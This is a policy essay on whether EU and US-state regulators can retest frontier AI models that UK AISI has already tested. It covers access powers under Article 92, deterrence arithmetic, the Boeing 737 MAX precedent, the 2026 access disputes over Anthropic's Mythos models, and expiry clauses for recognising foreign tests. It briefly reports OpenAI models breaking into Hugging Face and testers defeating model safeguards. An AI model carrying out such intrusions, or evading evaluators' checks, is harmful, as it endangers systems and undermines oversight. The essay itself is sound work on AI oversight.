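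### When the AI Office may evaluate a model

The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists two grounds on which the AI Office may evaluate a model, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The office may check whether a developer complies with the AI Act if the information it requested from the developer is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

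A foreign test could make it harder for the AI Office to justify a compliance check. The developer could argue that a thorough British report already gives the Office all the information it needs, so it has no reason to test the model again. The Office can investigate systemic risk even when it already has enough information, so it would do better to rely on that ground. A future law on recognition could settle this by stating that accepting a foreign result never prevents a later evaluation.

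It is less clear that the AI Office could choose models at random, as a tax authority chooses some returns to audit. The Office can investigate systemic risk without waiting for an alert. But it must state the purpose and reasons for each access request, and a developer might challenge a request whose only reason was a random draw.

Before it requests access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. This could make a retest unnecessary if the Office learned, for instance, that the British had tested an earlier version of the model.

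### How much access the Commission can demand

Under Article 2 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026, the Commission can ask for all the access that the developer's own employees have, and for more if the evaluation needs it. That can include the source code, the model's weights, the computers that run the model, and the means to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. The developer may not impose technical limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation.

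The Commission can also set a minimum speed, which is important for long tests. UK AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview a budget of 100 million tokens for its tests on simulated networks. One run of that length would take more than eleven days over a connection that handled 100 tokens a second, and just over one day at 1,000 tokens a second.

The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging, whereas UK AISI has to negotiate for the same guarantee.

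The AI Office can have independent experts do some of the work. Under Articles 3 and 4, the Commission can appoint them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement, or directly from the scientific panel. When it judges their independence, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and what contracts they have had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert, and the Commission can dismiss one if there is serious doubt about their independence.

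The regulation doesn't mention foreign government institutes. If the Commission wanted to appoint testers from UK AISI, it would have to consider the institute's access agreements with developers, though these wouldn't automatically disqualify it. Using UK AISI might make sense if the Commission doubted an American test, but would make little sense if it doubted a British one.

### Time, cost and sales in the meantime

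Neither Article 92 nor the regulation sets a maximum length for an evaluation. Each decision sets a deadline for giving access, and the developer must comply without undue delay. Before the deadline passes, the developer can ask for more time if it gives reasons. The Commission then considers whether an extension would harm the investigation.

There is no specific rule on who pays either. Presumably the Commission would pay its staff and experts, and the developer would pay to arrange access. Running the model may be the cheapest part. The median successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy network cost $168, so a hundred such runs would cost less than $17,000, which would cover an experienced engineer's pay for only a short time. If a regulator wanted developers to pay, it could charge all of them a flat levy. A developer would then have no financial reason to fight a particular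 retest, and its money would not go directly to the people testing its model.

The weakest part of the European arrangement is that the model stays on sale by default. Under Article 5, the Commission can order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. But it must first find a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects, and evidence that, at first sight, the developer has broken the Act. A suspicion that the British testers gave up too early would not be enough. The AI Office could therefore need evidence of danger before it could stop sales, even though the retest was meant to look for that evidence.

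The Commission might be able to act before a retest is finished. If the evaluators got past a model's safeguards in their first week, the Commission could use that finding to justify an interim measure while they completed the test. A retest can also have consequences long after a launch. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and a request for access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years (longer if there is a court case). It can also reopen a closed case if the earlier decision rested on misleading information or the model's systemic risks have changed significantly.

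### What a state could do

| Question | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| What can trigger a retest? | Insufficient information about compliance, or an investigation of systemic risk | The state has no power to order one |
| What access can officials get? | Whatever suits the evaluation, including all the access that the developer's employees have | What any customer can buy |
| Who pays? | No specific rule | The state, as a customer |
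| How long may it take? | The Commission sets a deadline for access in each case | No procedure exists |
| Does the model stay on sale? | Yes, unless the Commission orders otherwise | Yes |

SB 53 does not let California order a test, and New York and Illinois have similar laws. California's attorney general can subpoena documents in an investigation, but it is unclear whether a subpoena could require a company to let officials run its model.

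A state could buy an account like any other customer and test a released model. It might then be able to check whether the model's safeguards block dangerous requests, but it could not repeat the Zero Energy test, which UK AISI ran with the cyber safeguards off. The developer could also read every question the state asked.

A state would do better to ask for consent in advance. Credit for a foreign test is a favour, so the state could grant it only to developers that agree to a retest by a tester of the state's choice. It could copy the terms from Regulation 2026/1755, including access without logging. The private verification organisations that SB 813 establishes might carry out the retests. This method would not reach developers that never ask for credit, but the state would not have accepted a foreign test from them either.

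### When the threat of a retest deters

A right to retest can change how developers behave even if the regulator seldom uses it. Suppose a developer stands to gain G by getting a dangerous model through a lenient foreign test. The regulator retests with probability r, a retest exposes the danger with probability d, and the developer then pays a penalty F. Its expected penalty is r × d × F, so a developer that cares only about money will be deterred if

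r × d × F > G.

If the regulator retests one model in five (r = 0.2) and a retest exposes the danger half the time (d = 0.5), the developer has a 10% chance of being caught. The penalty must then be more than ten times the gain.

| Chance of a retest (r) | Chance that it exposes the danger (d) | The penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 40 times the gain |
| 20% | 50% | 10 times the gain |
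| 20% | 90% | 5.6 times the gain |
| 50% | 50% | 4 times the gain |
| 100% | 50% | 2 times the gain |

The formula assumes the developer keeps its gain after being caught. If the regulator also takes away the gain, the condition becomes r × d × F > (1 − r × d) × G, and with the same 10% chance, the penalty only has to exceed nine times the gain.

The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €40 billion is €1.2 billion. If the company has a 10% chance of being caught, that fine deters only gains of up to €120 million. Suppose a lenient test let the company launch a model two months early and raised its sales by 5% in those months. The extra revenue would be about €330 million, and even if only half of it was profit, the gain would exceed €120 million. At the same odds, California's maximum penalty of $1 million would deter only gains below $100,000, and the state has no power to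 order a retest.

Besides fining a developer, the Commission can restrict or withdraw its model, and losing European sales of a flagship product for six months could cost far more than €1.2 billion. The scandal could also drive away customers outside Europe. If a developer used the same trick on ten models, with a 10% chance of being caught each time, it would have a 65% chance of being caught at least once.

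A developer that has followed the rules can also be harder to punish. The AI Act allows fines for intentional or negligent breaches, and a developer whose model passed a respected foreign test could argue that it had good reason to think the model was safe. To keep the deterrent, a recognition law should provide that a foreign pass is no defence if the developer knew about the danger or hid it from the testers.

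The value of d may also be lower than it looks, because it is the chance of finding something that capable testers have already missed. That chance is smaller than the chance of finding an obvious danger in a model nobody has tested. If the AI Office used the same tools and similar prompts as UK AISI, it would probably miss the same things.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) relied on a foreign government's approval of an airliner and later did the work again. EASA has to approve an American airliner before European airlines can use it, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does most of the checking. EASA's head, Patrick Ky, told members of the European Parliament that an EU–US agreement in force since 2011 had gradually reduced the agency's involvement in projects the FAA approved, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return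 to Service* (2021).

Boeing applied to both regulators in 2012 for approval of the 737 MAX and obtained it in March 2017. EASA concentrated on the parts it knew to be new, such as the engines and cockpit displays, and paid too little attention to the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down. EASA wrote in its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) that MCAS was "not adequately highlighted" to it as either new or critical.

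MCAS relied on a single sensor, and if that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018. Nine days later the FAA ordered changes to pilots' instructions, and EASA endorsed the order the same day. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March, bringing the death toll from the two accidents to 346.

This time EASA grounded the aircraft a day before the FAA did, on 12 March 2019, and began its own review. The review took around 20 experts around 20 months, according to EASA (2020). They audited Boeing and the supplier of its flight computers, flew the aircraft, and tested failures in simulators.

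The review found problems beyond MCAS. The wires that controlled the tail were too close together, so one damaged bundle could have pushed the nose down even without MCAS. In some simulated failures, EASA's pilots got different results from those in Boeing's documents. EASA also barred the 737 MAX from using a type of high-precision approach because the agency's simulator tests did not fully support it.

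But EASA largely agreed with the FAA. It required the same hardware and software changes and added some procedures and training (Georgilidakis, 2021, *EASA*). The FAA published its final approval in November 2020, and EASA cleared the aircraft ten weeks later, after a 28-day public consultation. Airlines therefore waited only slightly longer than they would have for the FAA's approval alone.

EASA might not have prevented the crashes even if it had done everything itself from the start. When it first examined the 737 MAX, it chose to look closely at the rules on wiring and at how pilots handled false airspeed readings. Its later review found faults in both areas that the earlier, narrower examination had missed. A brief retest of an AI model could be just as misleading, especially if officials treated it as a second guarantee of safety.

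Even the full review depended on access to Boeing's simulator. Ky said EASA had carried out its own tests and "did not rely on others", but according to its report, the agency relied partly on other authorities' tests for one failure because the pandemic had limited its simulator time.

EASA also had leverage that the AI Office would lack. The 737 MAX could not carry passengers in Europe during the 20-month review, so Boeing had a strong reason to cooperate. An AI developer can normally keep selling its model while evaluators work, and if it has published the weights, nobody can recall them.

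### UK AISI tests Mythos while the EU waits

In 2026 a series of disputes strained Europe's ability to test American models. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to 12 large American companies and about 40 other organisations because of its skill at hacking. UK AISI tested the model and published the results. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports a Politico survey of eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic about the model, and that agency had not been able to test it.

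The Commission could not yet use Article 92, because its enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, described a second obstacle to Politico, saying the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not released the model on the European market. If it had, the company would have had binding duties. EU guidelines treat even internal use of a model as a release if, for example, the use is essential to a service in the EU, but nobody had established that this applied to Mythos.

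A regulator can therefore lack access to the models it most wants to test, those that the developer considers too dangerous to release widely. In April, the EU could have obtained British findings about Mythos but could not have checked them.

The Commission's spokesman said in May that it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access to the company's most advanced cyber model, whereas OpenAI had offered its own to the AI Office. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) quotes Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament (MEP), as saying that Europe could not claim strategic autonomy "if Washington decides which AI models we are allowed to see". Sandro Gozi, another French MEP, objected to depending on private companies as well as on foreign governments. Also in May, 30 MEPs from six political groups wrote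 to the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, to ask for access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The White House opposed wider access on security grounds and questioned whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more organisations. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic might have been trying to choose the best outside testers while limiting leaks and bureaucracy. He called the AI Office an unknown quantity and said UK AISI had a proven track record.

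If Law was right, developers preferred UK AISI because it had tested many models, and the EU's AI Office could not build a similar record without models to test. A regulator that always accepts foreign results will continue to lack such a record.

### The June export order

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. The order's wording was broad enough to cover British testers, and it also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. To comply, the company switched both models off for everybody, so officials in the United States lost access as well as those abroad.

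The US government feared that users could get round Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique for doing so had uncovered only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. UK AISI, the US government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, and none had found a method that worked broadly. Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process based on technical facts.

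The order in effect reopened the question after several testers had examined a model. Anthropic says that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The European rules at least require the Commission to give reasons when it requests access.

Fortune (2026) reported that after two weeks of talks the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The government lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on rules for future models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions, and some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

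The EU's right to retest would have been of little use against such an order. If the Commission had used its full powers to demand access in June, Anthropic would have had to break either European or American law. Anthropic disagreed with the American order but obeyed it, and would probably still have obeyed it at the risk of a European fine.

The dispute was still recent when Anthropic appeared before a committee of the European Parliament on 14 July. Dirk Gotink, a Dutch MEP, said the partnership with the United States might be less solid than Europeans had assumed. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that Kim van Sparrentak, another Dutch MEP, asked what the company was doing to stop anyone from using its model "for geopolitical gain". Donny Greenberg of Anthropic answered that the company was working with Washington on a stable framework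 for customers and governments around the world. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, said a new EU action plan would help organise access to models.

These MEPs objected to American control over access, not to the recognition of foreign tests. Their objection only partly applies to recognition, because Europe would depend on American companies for access even if it ran every test itself.

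### ENISA gets Mythos 5

On 24 August the AI Office sent developers requests for information, a modest first formal use of the Commission's new powers, and it has since appointed a lead scientific adviser on model testing, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office had apparently not opened an Article 92 evaluation by early December.

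Some politicians wanted it to move faster. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It is hard for a regulator to use a right to retest well if it is among the last to learn of a reason to retest.

On 10 September a Commission spokesman confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. This was five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model and three months after it agreed in principle to give access. ENISA had received GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. The Commission has not said whether political pressure led to the agreement with Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

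The threat of Article 92 may have helped, since access came less than six weeks after the power took effect. But OpenAI had shared its cyber model in May, before the Commission could compel access, so the developer's willingness probably mattered at least as much as the law.

ENISA's work also differs from an evaluation under the AI Act, because the agency tests the models by agreement with the companies and cannot itself fine them or withdraw a model. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 the agency received. If it got a version with strong safeguards, its results could not confirm or contradict a British test of the model with the safeguards off.

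### The White House and UK AISI

On 24 September, two weeks after ENISA got its access, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until the US government had tested them. The request, which put the British at risk of losing their access, came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before anyone shared the models with partners. One official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies", as quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

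The security argument has some force. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, each extra copy increases the risk of theft, and a government may want time to repair its own systems. But the argument is weaker when applied to Britain, a close ally whose testers had handled such models for years and whose own systems needed protection from the same flaws.

Anthropic had already withheld a model called Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. It said that only a group of American organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to include partners abroad. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the move that Politico reported was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing.

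The Trump administration reversed its request after 17 days, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. That is much longer than the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took in November, which was four days, and OpenAI released the model within days of them. If the request had still been in force then, Brussels might have had no British result to accept or doubt before the launch.

Britain has no law that would have helped. In August its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had told Sandle of Reuters that the government would look at regulation if that became a better way to keep its access. But a British law would have the same limit as Article 92 if Washington turned a request into an order.

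### Dependence and staff

A regulator that relied on UK AISI in 2026 depended on the quality of British testing, the goodwill of American developers, and decisions in Washington. If Washington cut the institute off, the regulator could do nothing about it. Deferring to a foreign tester therefore adds a dependence that the regulator might not notice until the results stop arriving. Accepting tests from several governments would help only if those governments did not all need the same permission.

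The EU's best protection is that developers want to sell to Europeans. Article 92 lets the EU use that interest to get access to models for testing, at least for models on its market and as long as the United States does not forbid it. California also has a large market, but no legal power to use it this way.

Access is useful only if a government has staff with the skills to use it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The AI Office as a whole had more than 125 people, but in late 2025 it was struggling to recruit, partly because of rigid pay scales and slow hiring. UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff and could pay above the usual government rates.

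A review on the scale of EASA's, with 20 experts working full time for 20 months, would take 400 person-months and occupy all 36 people in such a unit for eleven months. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the model under review would be out of date well before the review ended.

Spot checks are more realistic. Suppose a retest for one risk takes six people six weeks, each person works 44 weeks a year, and the unit spends half its time on retests. The unit could do 22 retests a year, enough to check five models for all four risks named in the EU Code. If developers released 25 important models a year, the unit could retest one in five of them, which is the r = 0.2 of the earlier example.

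The quality of those retests is a harder problem. In a field such as biological weapons, a new team may find very little that UK AISI missed. If d were only 10%, the penalty would have to exceed fifty times the gain, and the largest fine on a company with a turnover of €40 billion would deter only gains below €24 million. The AI Office could raise d by running some full tests of its own every year, including on models it has no reason to doubt, to give its staff enough practice to recognise a bad foreign test.

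## Expiry dates and withdrawal

A retest can expose one bad result, but it does little about a foreign institute whose work has slowly got worse or whose government has given it new aims. A regulator has to be able to stop recognising such an institute. A sunset clause ends recognition on a set date unless somebody renews it.

An expiry clause is a reply to the objection that nobody at home is accountable for a foreign government's verdict. If California recognised British tests permanently, opponents would have to get a repeal through both houses of the legislature. A two-year limit would shift that burden to supporters, because either house could end recognition by not voting to renew it. Supporters would then have to explain at each renewal why the state should keep trusting British testers.

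Between renewals, however, a binding law still leaves each verdict to the British. A busy legislature might also forget to renew a useful arrangement, and nobody would have defended ending it either.

No government is known to have put an expiry date on its acceptance of frontier AI tests, so the evidence comes from European data protection and finance.

### Four ways for recognition to end

A regulator can recognise a single test result or a tester's work in general. A result goes out of date when the model changes or people learn to draw more capability out of the model. If a tester's staff, methods or political leadership change, the regulator's earlier reasons for trusting it no longer hold.

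| What ends recognition | Example | Who has to act | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | Recognition of UK AISI's hacking tests ends after a year | Nobody | Anything that goes wrong before the date |
| A new model or major update | A result for GPT-6 Astra does not count for GPT-6.2 Astra | Whoever decides that an update is major | Better ways of using an unchanged model |
| A change in the tester's mandate | Recognition of the US AI Safety Institute ends when it becomes CAISI | Nobody, if the law defines the change clearly | A gradual shift in priorities that nobody announces |
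| Revocation for cause | Testers hid failed runs | The accepting regulator, which must give a reason | Faults the regulator cannot see or prefers to overlook |

The effect of a clause that ends recognition when a tester's mandate changes depends on its wording. Britain renamed its institute in 2025 and dropped bias from its priorities. A clause triggered by a new name would have ended recognition of every British test, while one triggered by a new list of priorities could have ended it only for tests for discrimination. Neither would have covered the White House's short-lived request in autumn 2026 that developers withhold new models from the institute, so a law might also suspend recognition when a tester loses access to models.

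Revoking acceptance for cause, as SB 53 requires when federal incident rules become too weak, is diplomatically difficult because the regulator has to accuse a friendly government of doing something wrong. It can say much less if it lets the acceptance expire.

### The finding on UK data protection

After Brexit, Britain kept the EU's data protection rules but could now change them. On 28 June 2021 the European Commission found that British law protected Europeans' data adequately, and for the first time it gave such a finding an expiry date. According to the Commission's *Data protection* (2021), the finding would lapse automatically after four years, any renewal would restart the adoption process, and the Commission could intervene earlier if protection weakened. Previous findings had typically continued by default, as the law firm K&L Gates noted in *EU-UK Adequacy Decisions Finalized*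 (2021).

Britain did change its rules. In October 2024 the government introduced a bill to amend them. On 24 June 2025, three days before the finding was due to expire, the Commission extended it by six months so that it could judge the finished law. It renewed the finding on 19 December, eight days before the new deadline. The new term runs for six years, until 27 December 2031, with a review after four.

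In the renewal, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2574* (2025), the Commission reviewed the parts of British law that had changed and kept its old assessment of the rest. One change let companies process data for certain purposes, such as preventing crime, without weighing their interests against the individual's in each case. The Commission accepted this partly because the law listed the purposes exhaustively and each had to serve a public interest. It also dropped its 2021 exclusion of data used for immigration control, because Britain had amended the law that led to the exclusion.

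The European Data Protection Board, which represents national regulators, approved the renewal but wanted some points clarified and the new law monitored, according to the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn. Member states approved it too. Two commissioners whom Europeans could hold to account, Henna Virkkunen and Michael McGrath, publicly defended the decision to keep trusting British law in the European Commission's *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow* (2025).

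The expiry date achieved less than a Commission spokesman promised in 2021. Agence Europe's *Personal data can flow freely from EU to UK for four years* quotes him calling it "a guarantee that the UK will remain in line with EU law". Britain moved away from EU law in several places and kept its status, because the EU requires essentially equivalent protection rather than identical rules. The deadline may have discouraged larger changes, but nobody can observe the changes British ministers decided against.

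### The extensions for UK clearing houses

One criticism of sunset clauses is that renewal becomes automatic once markets depend on the arrangement. The best evidence comes from clearing houses, which stand between the buyer and seller of a financial contract and protect each if the other defaults. EU banks rely heavily on clearing houses in London and can keep using them freely only if the European Commission finds British rules equivalent to the EU's.

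The Commission's first finding after Brexit lasted 18 months, until June 2022, to give banks time to move business to the EU. The next ran from 1 July 2022 to 30 June 2025, according to *EC* (2022), a notice from the law firm CMS. On 30 January 2025 the Commission adopted another, which lasts until 30 June 2028 and extends an arrangement planned for 18 months to seven and a half years.

The clearing business had not moved from London when the EU extended its banks' access to UK clearing houses until 2028. The Paypers' *Brussels extends EU banks' access to UK clearing houses until 2028* cites a Financial Times figure of about $3.5 trillion in nominal trades a day in London. Finance industry associations had jointly argued for the extension about six weeks earlier. PostTrade 360's *EU's extension of UK CCP equivalence to 2028 was appreciated mostly* observes that the EU's dependence on London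 is a reason both to extend the arrangement and to end it eventually.

These renewals were not quite automatic, since each required a public decision. The latest also gave the EU time to apply a new law meant to reduce what EU Reporter's *Commission extends time-limited equivalence for UK central counterparties* describes as overreliance on the British. But the Commission could not credibly threaten to let any of the deadlines pass, because European banks had nowhere else to take much of their business.

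An AI regulator that had relied on UK AISI for several years and hired no testers would be in much the same position. It could partly avoid this by building up its own staff during each term. It could also make a lapse less drastic by moving from recognition to reliance. After the expiry date, British tests would no longer satisfy a legal requirement, but officials could still read them as evidence.

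### The lapse for Swiss stock exchanges

Critics also say that governments use expiry dates to bargain over unrelated matters. In 2017 the European Commission found Swiss stock exchanges equivalent to European ones, which allowed EU investment firms to meet their trading obligations there. It limited the finding to one year and made an extension depend on progress towards a general EU-Swiss agreement, according to the Brussels think tank Bruegel. That agreement was to replace 120 bilateral deals, most of which had nothing to do with trading shares.

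In December 2018 the Commission extended the finding by six months. On 18 June 2019 it judged progress on the general agreement "insufficient", Agence Europe reported, and it let the finding lapse on 30 June. The next day Switzerland barred EU exchanges from trading certain Swiss shares (Swiss Federal Department of Finance, *FDF activates protective measure to protect stock exchange infrastructure*, 2019). The EU's restriction applied only to shares that also traded in the EU, so removing Swiss shares from EU exchanges let European firms keep buying them in Zurich.

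The Swiss Bankers Association complained in *Viability of Swiss stock exchange infrastructure protected* that Switzerland had long met every requirement. The bankers had an interest in saying so, but the Commission did let the finding lapse because of the stalled agreement, not a fault in Swiss trading rules. The International Bar Association, in *Brexit*, called the loss of equivalence a punishment and took it as a warning for London.

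The Swiss and clearing house cases suggest that which criticism applies depends on how much harm losing the finding would do. The Commission could use the Swiss finding as leverage because losing it would do Europeans limited harm, but it kept renewing the finding on London clearing houses because losing that one could have caused a financial crisis. These are only a few decisions by one institution, though, and the renewal of the data finding shows that a serious review is possible even when many companies depend on the result.

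Letting its acceptance of AI tests expire would give the EU little leverage over Britain, which gains little when the EU accepts its results. It would give the EU more leverage over the United States, because American developers could no longer use CAISI's tests in Europe, but the US government could retaliate. In both cases the EU would be giving up safety information to gain an advantage in an unrelated dispute.

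A law could forbid this by listing the only permitted grounds for refusing to renew, such as weaker methods or political interference with results. That would take some control from the elected politicians whom the clause was meant to make responsible. A milder rule would let them refuse for any reason, but only after technical staff had published an assessment of the foreign tester. Voters could then see when a refusal had nothing to do with safety.

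### How long a term should last for AI

Data protection law changes slowly enough for a four-year term to make sense, but AI models change much faster. METR tracks them by their time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert time, that a model should complete with a given reliability, commonly 50%. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks.

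If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, after t months it would be 2^(t/3.6) times its starting value. The last column of the table shows the growth if progress slowed to one doubling a year.

| Term | Doublings at 3.6 months each | Rise in time horizon | Rise if a doubling took 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 10-fold | 2-fold |
| 2 years | 6.7 | 100-fold | 4-fold |
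| 4 years (UK data, 2021) | 13.3 | 10,000-fold | 16-fold |
| 6 years (UK data, 2025) | 20 | 1,000,000-fold | 64-fold |

The rows for longer terms at the faster rate are not forecasts. Public models had reached a time horizon of up to 27 hours, and four years of growth at that rate would bring them to tasks that would take one expert about 140 years. But even at the slow rate, the time horizon would grow sixteenfold over a four-year term, and a regulator that adopted that term would still be trusting methods chosen for the earlier models.

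The doubling time seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long humans take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If a doubling time of 3.6 months is off by 10% in either direction, the horizons would grow between 8-fold and 13-fold in a year. The horizons themselves were less reliable, since one plausible kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

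It is harder to say what a tenfold rise means for safety. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold rises. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the trend exaggerates what models can do in real work. Naam calculates that, at 80% reliability, estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own staff's work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's newer tests included tasks that need judgement, such as designing an AI evaluation, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

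These doubts would weaken the case for short terms if dangerous abilities depended mainly on judgement, but hacking is closer to the software tasks on which models improve fastest. Hacking tests have also aged quickly. No model could pass UK AISI's Zero Energy network test in the summer of 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, passed it, and by the autumn the test could no longer separate the strongest models.

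A regulator can use the formula to set the term by first choosing how much growth it will tolerate. If it wants to review a test method before the time horizon has risen fourfold, which takes two doublings of 3.6 months each, the term should be about seven months. For a tenfold rise, it is a year.

The calculation applies much more to methods and results than to institutions. Good testers stay competent for longer than 3.6 months, so a regulator could recognise an institute for two or three years while reviewing its test methods every year. A four-year term would probably still be too long, since the Commerce Department renamed the American institute and gave it a new mission within two years.

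### What short terms cost

Every renewal takes staff away from testing. Suppose it takes four people six months, or two person-years, to review one foreign tester. With three recognised testers and one-year terms, reviews would occupy six people full time, a sixth of the AI Office's 36-person evaluation unit. Four-year terms would reduce that to one and a half people. An overworked unit might also start renewing testers without reviewing them, in which case frequent renewals would produce less scrutiny than rare ones.

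The regulator could reduce the work by reviewing only what had changed, as the Commission did in 2025. For an AI tester, the changes might include new test methods, new priorities, departures of senior staff and any errors found since the last review. The regulator would still need a full review now and then, because many small changes can add up.

Short terms also make planning harder for developers. If recognition of British tests were due to expire in February, a company planning to launch a model in March would not know whether a British test would count. The law could require a decision on renewal at least three months before expiry, and let results obtained before a lapse remain valid for the model tested.

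### Tying a result to a model version

A regulator could treat each test result as valid until the developer changes the model, instead of giving it an expiry date. This suits irregular releases better than a calendar does. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only four months after GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the earlier model's results were of little use in judging the later one. An unchanged older model would not need another test merely because a year had passed.

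It is hard to decide what counts as a new version. Developers choose the version numbers, and if a major update requires a new test, they have a reason to call it minor. Version numbers also don't reliably show how much a model has changed. The median cost of a successful attack on Zero Energy fell by about three-fifths from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. A law could instead require a new test whenever a developer retrains the model, weakens its safeguards or gives it powerful new tools, and require developers to report every change so that the regulator can check.

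An unchanged model can also become more dangerous. Claude Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when its test budget ran out, so cheaper computing could let ordinary users get more from the same model than the testers did. Someone may also publish a new way around its safeguards. A test result therefore needs an expiry date, perhaps a year after the test, as well as a model version. To extend that date, testers could repeat a small part of the original test with the latest tools and a larger budget, and run the whole test again only if the model did noticeably better than before.
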